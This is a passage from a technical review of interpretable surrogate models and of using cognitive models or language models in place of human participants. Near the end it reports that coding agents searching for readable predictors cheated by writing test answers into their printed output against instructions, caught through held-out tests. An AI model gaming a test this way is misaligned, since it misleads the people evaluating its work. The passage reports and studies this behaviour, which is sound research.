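The predicted rank agreement was off by an average of 0.017 on the Loan, Default and Creditcard data, and never by more than 0.039. On Fraudecom, the average error was 0.236. In three of the five fits, ρ was about 0.96, which gives a predicted rank agreement of 0.82, but the observed value was about 0.98. In another, ρ was 0.973, which gives a prediction of 0.85, but the observed value was 0.44. Fraudecom's main features are counts with few distinct values, so many customers have tied scores and the distribution is far from bell-shaped.

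A lender could use the formula to avoid building a directional rule that cannot match the equation. But the formula predicts only fidelity, and the Default results show that a rule can rank customers quite differently from the equation and still predict just as well.

### Which form people preferred

Lumadjeng and colleagues also showed 36 people the four simpler forms of the Loan and Fraudecom models. The participants rated how easy each form was to understand and chose the one they would use in practice, without knowing how well any of them predicted. On both datasets, participants found the directional rule, scorecard and tally easier to understand than the pruned equation.

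Their preferences depended on their background. The comparison covers 14 people from finance or risk, three of whom also did AI research, and 20 other AI researchers:

| Preferred form | Finance or risk | AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Directional rule | 57% | 18% |
| Scorecard or tally | 29% | 72% |
| Pruned equation | 14% | 10% |

Surprisingly, finance staff didn't favour scorecards, which their industry already uses. But the groups are small. With one choice per dataset, 57% of the finance group's choices is only about 16 out of 28.

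The assessment is also weak evidence about understanding. Participants correctly identified how a stated condition affected the prediction in 92% to 100% of answers, so that question couldn't distinguish between the forms. Nobody had to work out a decision for a customer. Lumadjeng and colleagues describe the assessment as exploratory.

A forward-simulation test would probably have exposed a problem with the directional rule. Participants saw the rule written as a sentence. For the Loan data, it began "Predict default when total interest received is high, total payment is low" and then listed five more conditions. The sentence gives no threshold for "high" and doesn't specify what to predict when only some conditions hold. The rank agreement of 0.568 is for the formula behind the sentence, and participants never saw that formula. Someone who took the sentence to require all seven conditions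 would in effect be using a very strict tally.

### Short rules taken from a forest

A black box has no equation to simplify, so researchers fit a surrogate in each format and compare their fidelity. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) did this for local surrogates of neural networks. As the networks became more complex, linear surrogates lost fidelity fastest. Ordinary trees also lost fidelity because they can only approximate a curved boundary in steps. The paper's own hybrid of a tree and a neural network stayed more faithful than either, but the comparison did not test whether people can read it.

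Yuan, Barr and colleagues (2022), in *Visual Exploration of Machine Learning Model Behavior with Hierarchical Surrogate Rule Sets*, tried to combine the short conditions of rules with the structure of a tree. Their method has four steps:

1. Train a random forest of 100 trees on the black box's outputs.
2. Treat each path in the forest as a rule, and keep the rules that are short enough, cover enough cases and agree with the black box often enough.
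3. Repeatedly pick the rule that covers the most cases not yet covered, until there is little left to gain.
4. Merge rules that start with the same conditions into a hierarchy.

The last step doesn't affect fidelity because it leaves the rules unchanged. Suppose the rules are "*a* and *b*", "*a* and *c*", "*a* and *d*" and "*c* and *d*". A flat list contains eight conditions, while the hierarchy contains six because *a* appears once instead of three times.

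One study compared rule sets with single surrogate trees on ten datasets, using neural networks and support vector machines as the black boxes. Each rule or tree path had to match the black box on at least 85% of the cases it covered. This set a minimum for fidelity, so the formats differed mainly in coverage. On most two-class datasets, rules with at most two conditions covered nearly all the data, while trees needed considerably longer paths to do the same.

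The rule sets usually had more rules than the trees had usable paths, but about 15 rules were enough on nine of the ten datasets. Trees grown large enough to cover the data needed a similar number of paths. The rules have an advantage because each one can start with any feature, whereas every path in a tree has to begin with the same test.

Fidelity had less room to improve. When Yuan and colleagues raised the minimum fidelity towards 90%, coverage dropped sharply on all ten datasets, because too few short rules were that faithful. Meeting the higher minimum would mean accepting longer rules or leaving more cases unexplained. Hybrid models, described in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, use rules to decide the cases they cover and pass the rest to the black box.

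The fidelity figures may be somewhat optimistic because they come from the data used to build the rules. In the comparison with trees, a rule could qualify by covering just five cases if it matched the black box on all five, which can easily happen by chance when an algorithm searches a whole forest.

### A large tree that nobody has to read

A surrogate can be very large if people see only a small part of it. In *LIMEtree*, Sokol and Flach (2020) use this idea to explain how a neural network classifies a photograph. They divide the photograph into segments and create versions of it with different segments blacked out. A tree then learns the network's output for each version, with one test per segment.

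With *d* segments there are 2^*d* versions, so ten segments give 1,024. A tree with a leaf for each version can store the network's exact output for every one. Its fidelity on these versions is then perfect, but 1,024 leaves are too many to read comfortably.

Sokol and Flach instead show people an answer taken from the tree. In one example, the network gave "tennis ball" a probability of over 99% for a photograph of a dog with a ball. Someone could ask what would make the network predict "golden retriever" with the ball still visible. The tree's answer was to black out two other segments of the photograph, which raised the probability of "golden retriever" to 91%. That answer is equally short whether the tree has ten leaves or a thousand, so limiting the tree's size would reduce fidelity without making the answer simpler.

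On 100 photographs, LIME's weighted models had an average weighted squared error of 0.034 for the network's top class. A tree that used about half the available depth had an error of 0.007, and the complete tree had no error.

This perfect fidelity applies only to versions of one photograph, and it depends on how the segments are hidden. In another example, Sokol and Flach left only one segment of a photograph of a dog visible. When they filled each hidden segment with its average colour, the network gave "Eskimo dog" a probability of 77%. When they blacked out the hidden segments instead, its top answer was "Siberian husky". A complete tree built with either method would reproduce that method's results exactly, but the two trees would explain the same network differently.

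The guarantee also fails for most tabular data. A surrogate might replace exact incomes with ranges, but the black box can treat two incomes in the same range differently, and no single leaf can match both. *LIMETREE* (2025), the later journal version, reports tests in which complete trees were exact on three image datasets but not on two tabular ones.

A complete tree is in effect a stored list of the black box's answers. Sokol and Flach point out that one can answer a what-if question by querying the black box directly. The tree is more useful for searching, for example to find the smallest change that leads to a particular answer.

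They also ran a pilot study with eight people, who answered 25% more questions correctly with the trees than with LIME. Everyone rated LIME easy or very easy to use, and the trees difficult or very difficult. But participants had to read a tree of depth 3 themselves, so the study didn't test the short extracted answers that are supposed to make a large tree acceptable.

### Rules written as programs

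Letting each rule do more can also increase fidelity without adding rules. For example, a program can test in one line whether an applicant's debt is below a third of their income, which an ordinary tree can't do because the test involves two features at once.

Kumar, Cohen and Cohen (2026), in *Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data*, used a language model to write such rules. Their system, CLIPPER, shows the language model up to 100 labelled examples, favouring ones the existing rules don't explain, and asks for one new rule as a short Python function. It tests the rule on all the training data, gives it a weight if it helps, and repeats. The finished classifier adds up the weights of the rules that apply to a case and no longer needs the language model.

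SLIPPER is an older algorithm that combines rules in the same way as CLIPPER but finds them by searching through simple conditions. On seven tabular datasets with 1,200 training examples each, CLIPPER averaged 22.5% error and SLIPPER averaged 23.4% when both worked from samples of 100. SLIPPER reached 22.0% when it could search all the data, and CLIPPER reached 21.7% when its prompt also listed the best single condition for each feature.

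The gains were larger on five text datasets for detecting spam and judging sentiment:

| Method, with 750 training examples | Average error |
|---|---|
| Older search, testing which words appear | 26.0% |
| Language model, testing which words appear | 16.4% |
| Language model, testing any text pattern | 14.8% |

Most of the improvement came from choosing better words, and only 1.6 points came from the richer format. The format made a clearer difference when the rules had to extract values from medical notes. Rules written as Python functions scored 93.7 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall, while rules limited to text patterns scored 90.8. This is partly because a program can calculate, for example by converting "233 k" into 233,000.

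These figures measure accuracy, not fidelity, because CLIPPER learned from true labels. It could be trained on a black box's outputs instead, but it might lose some of its advantage. With 250 training examples, the error rose from 22.7% to 23.8% when Kumar and colleagues replaced the names of features and categories with meaningless codes. That suggests the language model was using general knowledge about what is likely to be true, which would help less in predicting a black box's mistakes.

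The number of rules is also a worse guide to readability here than usual. With 2,000 training examples, CLIPPER's classifiers had between 10 and 17 rules on average, depending on the version, and SLIPPER's had 9. But one Python rule can contain several operations, and Kumar and colleagues say that their counts don't measure human effort. To classify a case, the reader also has to add up the weights of all the rules that apply to it.

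### When a faithful surrogate misses what matters

High fidelity doesn't guarantee that a surrogate captures what makes the black box accurate. In Eshbaugh (2025), *Faithful to What?*, a neural network predicted people's medical insurance costs, and a linear surrogate imitated the network. The score for each comparison was R², the share of variation explained:

| Model | R² against actual costs |
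|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.87 |
| Linear model trained on actual costs | 0.78 |
| Linear surrogate of the network | 0.67 |

The surrogate predicted the network's outputs with an R² of 0.92, which most people would consider faithful. But the network outperformed the ordinary linear model by only 0.09, so the small part the surrogate missed could easily contain most of that improvement.

It is harder to explain why the surrogate did so much worse than the ordinary linear model. If Eshbaugh fitted both linear models by least squares and scored everything on the same cases, the gap of 0.11 would mean that a simple linear correction could raise the network's R² from 0.87 to 0.98. Good training would probably have captured such an easy improvement already, so differences in the data or the fitting may have contributed to the gap.

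A second experiment, on California house prices, is better evidence that fidelity and accuracy can diverge. Eshbaugh trained a network on the middle 80% of the income distribution, then tested it on both that group and the top 10%. The network was much less accurate in the top group, but the surrogate's fidelity was about 0.65 in both. The surrogate's typical error was 0.20 higher than the network's in the middle group and 0.09 lower in the top group.

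A surrogate can still be useful when its purpose is to explain the black box. If a lender uses a network to reject people, those people need to know what the network does, even where it is wrong. In an example from *ReasonX*, a surrogate tree of depth 3 agreed with an XGBoost model on 92.1% of new cases. For one person's income prediction, the surrogate used education, while a tree trained directly on the data used age. The second tree might be a good model of income, but it would be the wrong explanation of the XGBoost model's prediction.

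### What small models cost in accuracy

If the surrogate will replace the black box instead of explaining it, accuracy matters more than fidelity. Researchers have compared small models with black boxes on 90 public datasets, limiting trees, rule sets and linear models to seven elements each. The best black box beat the best small model on 62 of the datasets. The difference was small on most of them but very large on a few, and on a few others the small model was far better.

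They also trained small surrogates of the best black box. On average, these were slightly more accurate than small models trained directly on the data, the opposite of what Eshbaugh found for insurance costs. The benefit appeared only on datasets where the black box was better to begin with. This may be because the black box smooths out noise in the labels, which gives the small model a cleaner pattern to learn.

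The comparison favours the surrogates, however. The researchers used the test data to pick the most accurate surrogate from five types, but the most accurate directly trained small model from only three. The best of five tends to score higher than the best of three even if all the models are equally good, so this could account for some or all of the small benefit. Anyone who wants a small model to make decisions can train it both ways and compare the results on new data.

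## Can a cognitive model or a language model stand in for people?

An algorithm that searches for a good surrogate may try hundreds of candidates, too many to test on people. When Bin Rawshan and colleagues compared rules with weights, 340 people each received £7.00 and spent an average of 51 minutes. That comes to about 290 hours and £2,400 to test eight surrogates.

Size measures are quick to compute but miss much of what people find hard, and the formula that Virgolin and colleagues fitted to survey answers covers only equations. More recently, researchers have built systems that take the tests in place of people. Some are cognitive models, which simulate the steps a person goes through, including forgetting and saving effort. Others are language models, which receive a surrogate as text and answer questions about it.

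### Simulating someone who uses a surrogate

CoXAM, the cognitive model that Bin Rawshan and colleagues tested, simulates a person using a tree or a table of weights to predict or change a black box's output.

CoXAM stores what the simulated person has read as separate facts. Each weight is one fact. A tree takes more of them, because the attribute at each test, its threshold, its branches and the label at each leaf all count separately. The person's chance of recalling a fact depends on its activation:

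activation = ln(Σⱼ tⱼ^(−0.5)) − mismatches + noise

Here tⱼ is the time since the person's *j*-th use of the fact, and the mismatches are the ways the fact differs from what the person is trying to recall. Recall fails if the activation is below a threshold. Ten uses 100 seconds ago count as much as one use a second ago, because 10 × 100^(−0.5) = 1.

This suggests why people remembered weights better than trees. Following a path through a depth-3 tree from memory can take ten recalls, three for each of the three tests and one for the leaf. If each recall had an independent 95% chance of success, all ten would succeed about 60% of the time. By contrast, someone who forgets one of six weights can still add up the other five.

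The simulated person has seven strategies, which come from the students who thought aloud. Three are for forward simulation: following the tree, doing rough arithmetic with the weights, and going by an overall impression. The overall impression starts from only the sign of each weight and adjusts after feedback. The other four are for counterfactual simulation: running the arithmetic backwards, running the overall impression backwards, pushing an attribute past one of the tree's thresholds, and repeating a change from an earlier case.

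In forward simulation, each strategy produces evidence for an answer. With weights, the strength of the evidence is

e = |Σ wᵣxᵣ| / Σ |wᵣxᵣ|

where wᵣxᵣ is an attribute's weight times its value. If three attributes contribute 5, 2 and 1, they all point the same way and e is 1. If they contribute 5, −2 and −1, e is only 2/8, or 0.25.

CoXAM turns this into an answer with a drift-diffusion model, a standard account of quick decisions in which noisy evidence builds up until it reaches a boundary. With *a* for effort and ν for noise, the approximate results are

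P(answer follows the evidence) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2*a*e/ν²))

expected time = (*a*/e) × tanh(*a*e/ν²)

With *a* and ν both equal to 1, the person follows the clear evidence 88% of the time and the mixed evidence 62% of the time. Doubling the effort on the mixed case raises that rate from 62% to 73% but takes almost four times as long.

For trees, e is the sum of the distances between the attributes and the thresholds along the path. This choice is questionable because a large distance at one test makes up for a tiny one at another, although a single wrong turn can lead to the wrong leaf. Extending a path also never reduces the evidence, so depth adds to the simulated person's reading time and recalls but makes the evidence look stronger.

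Finally, CoXAM gives each strategy a value:

value = P(correct) − γ × expected time

"Correct" means matching the black box, and γ is how much this person values a second. The time includes one second for each item read and two for each calculation. A small neural network, first trained by trial and error on other datasets, learns to pick strategies with a high value.

For the wine data with the explanation on the screen, CoXAM's simulated people were right 75.5% of the time and took 11.2 seconds when they went by overall impression. When they followed the tree, they were right 72.1% of the time and took 8.7 seconds. The tree is the better choice for anyone willing to give up more than about 1.4 percentage points of accuracy for each second saved. CoXAM did favour the tree when both formats were available.

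### How well CoXAM fits people's answers

Bin Rawshan and colleagues fitted three settings to each participant's 40 forward trials: the recall threshold, the noise and the value of time. They scored the fitted model on the probability it gave to the participant's actual answers, using the negative log-likelihood (the sum of −ln(probability) over the 40 answers), where lower is better. One baseline assumed that people follow the surrogate, with some random mistakes. Another predicted each answer from similar earlier cases, without using the explanation.

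| Data and format | CoXAM | Follows the surrogate | Similar earlier cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wine, tree | 18.9 | 26.8 | 29.7 |
| Wine, weights | 19.9 | 28.0 | 30.1 |
| Mushrooms, tree | 20.7 | 21.7 | 24.0 |
| Mushrooms, weights | 21.5 | 37.0 | 28.1 |

CoXAM has the best score in every row, but the baselines are weak. Giving each of the 40 answers a 50% probability would score 40 × ln 2, or 27.7, which is better than five of the eight baseline scores. CoXAM's scores mean it typically gave people's actual answers a probability of about 60%.

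A model with more settings can fit better just because it is more flexible. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) corrects for this by adding a penalty for each setting. On BIC, CoXAM still fits better than a coin flip in every row, but for mushrooms with a tree, assuming that people follow the surrogate gives a better score than CoXAM (47.1 against 52.5, where lower is better).

CoXAM does much better on averages, which are what matter for comparing formats. Across 12 combinations of data, format and testing condition, its accuracy in forward simulation correlated with people's accuracy at 0.91 and was typically off by 1.8 percentage points. But its settings came from the same people's answers, so this shows that CoXAM can reproduce a finished experiment, which is easier than predicting a new one.

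The counterfactual results are less convincing. The correlation was 0.72 and the typical error was 5.5 points. CoXAM's predictions of which attribute people would change were better than those of a baseline that picks attributes by their importance to the network, but the BIC figures for this comparison include no penalty for CoXAM's three settings. With a penalty for all three, the baseline would lead in four of the six groups. CoXAM would still lead in all six if only two were penalized, which is arguably fairer because the third affects only how far CoXAM predicts people will move an attribute.

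A cognitive model can also supply numbers that are missing from an experiment. For CoXAM's simulated people, we know both how often a counterfactual change altered the surrogate's output and how often it altered the network's. On the wine data with the tree shown, pushing an attribute past a threshold changed the tree's output 61% of the time but the network's only 33% of the time. If real people behave similarly, many of their failures came from the surrogate rather than from misreading it.

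CoXAM is much less useful for choosing between a tree, a rule set and a rule list. Bin Rawshan and colleagues suggest converting all three to one logical form, a list of alternative sets of conditions, but acknowledge that this ignores differences in how hard each format is to read. The lender's rule set and tree could then get the same score, as they do with interaction strength.

### Running experiments on simulated people

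The same team built a second model, *CoAX* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026), for two kinds of explanations of individual predictions. Importance scores show how strongly each attribute supported a prediction, while attribution scores also show which attributes counted against it. CoAX assumes that people compare new cases with ones they remember, giving more weight to similar or recent cases. People can also add up the scores, or ignore the explanation and focus on the few attributes that seem to matter.

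CoAX was fitted to 335 people who each predicted a black box's outputs on one of three datasets. When people saw importance scores, 22% to 35% of sessions best matched a strategy that ignores the scores. When they saw attribution scores, every session matched a strategy of adding up the scores, except those of people who seemed to answer at random.

CoAX's average accuracy across conditions was very close to people's, with a correlation of 0.988. It was less successful at predicting individuals. It assigned their answers a higher probability than three machine-learning baselines did, but two of those baselines had a better BIC for attribution scores. On the 18 answers in each test, CoAX's average BIC was between 25.7 and 26.0, where lower is better. A coin toss, which has no settings to fit, would get about 25.0. Eighteen answers are probably too few to justify fitting several settings to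 each person.

Bin Rawshan and colleagues then used CoAX to run experiments that would be expensive with people. They simulated 100 people per condition and varied the number of training examples from 1 to 13, the number of attributes from 1 to 9 and the method that produced the scores. Some of the predictions were:

- Without an explanation on the screen, accuracy rises with more training examples and then levels off. With attribution scores on the screen, it is high from the start.
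- More attributes make people less accurate without an explanation, but more accurate with attribution scores.
- SHAP and LIME help about equally, although LIME is slightly worse for attribution. A simpler method based on the network's gradients helps least.

These are hypotheses for later studies to check. The first follows partly from CoAX's assumption that people with attribution scores just add them up, which takes no training. The second is a larger extrapolation, because the real participants saw only five attributes. CoAX kept the mix of strategies fitted to those people, but someone facing nine scores might give up on adding.

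### Giving the test to a language model

Using a language model in place of people requires no theory of memory or strategy. In *AGENTIC-IMODELS*, Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026) gave a language model the printed form of a fitted predictor and asked it questions about the predictor. They wanted tools suited to AI agents that analyze data, and their score explicitly measures interpretability for agents.

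Each test has four steps:

1. Generate data from a known formula, such as y = 3x₀ + 2x₁ plus noise, with a third feature that has no effect.
2. Fit the predictor to the data and print it as text. A linear model might print y = 2.98x₀ + 1.97x₁ + 0.03x₂ + 0.01.
3. Give a language model, GPT-4o in most runs, only this text and a question.
4. Mark the answer right or wrong, with some tolerance for numbers.

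The score is the share of tests passed. There are 200 tests in six groups, and some questions proved much harder than others:

| Group | Tests | Example | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which features matter | 32 | Name the most important feature | 97% |
| Predicting an output | 43 | Predict with twelve active features | 24% |
| Effects of a change | 32 | Say whether the output rises or falls | 82% |
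| Working backwards | 28 | Find the input that gives a target output | 25% |
| Structure | 28 | Say whether ten operations are enough to compute the output | 81% |
| Complicated functions | 37 | Predict when two features interact | 50% |

The percentages pool all the predictors in the study, so they reflect both the question and what the predictors printed.

The score depends heavily on format. From the linear equation above, predicting the output at x₀ = 3 takes one multiplication and one addition. Finding the x₀ that gives an output of 8.95, with the other features at zero, uses the same information but requires solving the equation. In the paper's example, GPT-4o passed three questions about a linear model and failed one that required finding an input from an output. Singh and colleagues note that a decision tree would make this kind of question easier, because its leaves already show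 the possible outputs.

This is an advantage over functional complexity, which has the same value for a tree and a rule set that make the same decisions. But the study printed each predictor in its own format, so the scores reflect both the format and what the predictor had learned. Printing one function in several formats and asking the same questions would isolate the effect of format.

### Searching for models with a high score

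Singh and colleagues used the score to design new predictors automatically. A coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs programs, edited a predictor's code, measured its test score and its accuracy on 65 real datasets, then repeated the process. Over ten runs, the agent tried 716 predictors and used about 38,000 test questions. Testing each predictor with 20 people, the minimum per condition in the CoXAM study, would have required more than 14,000 participants.

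The table compares some of the results. The error rank runs from 0 for the most accurate to 1 for the least.

| Predictor | Test score | Error rank |
|---|---|---|
| TabPFN, a large pre-trained neural network | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| Ordinary linear regression | 0.69 | 0.60–0.82 |
| Small tree with at most 8 leaves | 0.66 | 0.60–0.82 |
| HingeEBM (found by the search) | 0.71 | 0.19 |
| TeacherStudentRuleSpline (found by the search) | 0.80 | 0.36 |
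| Tree with 4 leaves (found by the search) | 0.71 | 0.59 |

HingeEBM is nearly as accurate as TabPFN and has a better test score than linear regression because it shows only a linear equation but adds a correction from a hidden second model to its predictions.

In one example, the true effect of x₂ has a slope of 1.5 above zero and 0.3 below, but HingeEBM printed a single slope of 1.54. With the other two features at zero and x₂ = −2, the printed equation gives about −3.2, while the true value is −0.6. According to Singh and colleagues, the hidden part of the model captures the change in slope, so the actual prediction should be much closer to −0.6 than someone relying on the equation would expect.

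The printed equation is in effect a surrogate for the whole predictor. It can still do well in the tests because they use artificial data, often from simple formulas that an equation captures almost completely. The accuracy figures come from real data, where the part of the predictor not shown in the equation can contribute more to the predictions. We would need to know the equation's fidelity on the 65 real datasets to judge how readable HingeEBM is. The four-leaf tree is a smaller but more believable improvement.

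Some of the agents cheated more directly by writing test answers into the printed text, which the instructions prohibited. The search used only 43 of the tests. Singh and colleagues held back the other 157 and caught the cheating because the predictors that cheated did much worse on them. The scores in the table come from the held-back tests. Among the remaining predictors, scores on the two sets had a correlation of 0.65.

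When the tests were repeated with other language models, scores from GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 had correlations of 0.83 and 0.85 with GPT-4o's. The ranking therefore doesn't depend on one model, but the size of the improvement does. When GPT-5.4 did the marking throughout a search, the best new predictors scored 0.73 and ordinary linear regression scored 0.69, a difference of about six questions out of 157.

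### Answering without the explanation

A language model, like a person, may know enough about a subject to predict a black box's output without using the explanation. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) tested how serious this problem is for language models. Their black boxes were text classifiers that judged, for example, whether a film review was positive or which profession a biography described.

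A language model was given examples of a classifier's decisions, with or without explanations, and predicted the classifier's decisions on new texts. As in Hase and Bansal's study, the classifier was wrong on half the cases, so always giving the true answer would score only 0.5. On several datasets, language models scored above 0.7 when given only the task and the class names. That requires matching at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes, presumably because the same texts mislead both.

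Explanations added little. For three of the four language models, the most helpful kind of explanation generally raised scores by one to three points. The fourth model, which was the weakest, did worse with explanations. On one set of film reviews, all four mostly gave the true answer and matched the classifier only about half the time. Telling a language model to imitate the classifier generally lowered its score.

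The quality of the explanation hardly affected the score either. To explain what the classifier associated with dentists, one method listed words such as "dentistry" and "teeth", while another listed "scholarship" and "professor" as signs that someone was not a dentist. Both methods averaged 0.712 on the set of professions that included dentists.

Poché and colleagues found that replacing the class names with labels such as "Class 0", so that knowing the subject is not enough, creates another shortcut. They added an explanation that gives only the real name of the predicted class. It contains no information about how the classifier decides, but it shows the language model what "Class 0" means, and it beat every genuine method.

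They recommend including a useless explanation of this kind as a check, using several language models, testing more of the classifier's mistakes and choosing tasks that a language model can't easily solve by itself. The language models they used had at most 15 billion parameters and did not reason before answering, so larger ones might make better use of explanations and might also be better at solving the task directly.

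This problem affects the tests by Singh and colleagues less, because nobody has background knowledge about a feature called x₀. But a language model can still guess. GPT-5.4 more often declined to answer when the printed text lacked the information, and its score for TabPFN was close to zero. Much of GPT-4o's 0.17 was therefore probably luck.

### Does easy for a language model mean easy for a person?

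Singh and colleagues say it is unclear how well their score measures interpretability for people. The human experiments give reasons for doubt. Piltaver and colleagues' respondents strongly preferred a graphical tree to a plain-text one, but the language model gets only plain text. People also found trees harder to remember than to read, but the language model can see the printed predictor throughout the test.

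Response time is a bigger gap. In several experiments, harder models slowed people down without making them much less accurate, and a score based only on right answers would not show that. Even CoXAM uses time mainly to choose between strategies, and Bin Rawshan and colleagues did not try to match people's response times precisely.

Studies outside this field also give reasons for caution. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) found that language models' answers diverged from people's when small changes in wording greatly changed a question's meaning, even with CENTAUR, a model trained on data from psychology experiments. They recommend checking the models' answers against human answers for every new application. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) describes earlier work by Aher and colleagues in which simulated participants reproduced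 classic effects but were unrealistically accurate.

A stand-in doesn't need to match people's scores exactly if researchers only want to know which format is better. Suppose people answer 80% of questions correctly with one format and 70% with another. A language model that scores ten points too high on both still ranks them correctly. But if it scores six points too low on the first and six too high on the second, it gets 74% and 76%, which reverses the ranking. The ranking is sure to be correct only if the model's two errors differ by less than people's two scores do.

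Errors that differ by format are to be expected, because language models and people find different things difficult. A search makes the problem worse, because it tends to pick candidates that the stand-in overrates. Bin Rawshan and colleagues suggest that developers could train explanation methods against a fast copy of CoXAM, but warn against relying on it too much and say that studies with real users remain essential.

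De Bona and colleagues showed that language models could reproduce the conclusions of a single human study. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026), the broadest check against people so far, later compared rankings by 14 language models that can also process images with the results of five human studies of explanations. Agreement varied with the model and the task, so a good match in one study is weak evidence that the same language model will rank trees, tables and scorecards as people would.

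Using simulated participants to test survey questions is safer, because their answers don't have to match people's. *UnexpectedParrots* generates 50 simulated participants with different backgrounds and examines their reasoning to see whether they all interpret a question as intended. Researchers can then fix an ambiguous question before they ask people.
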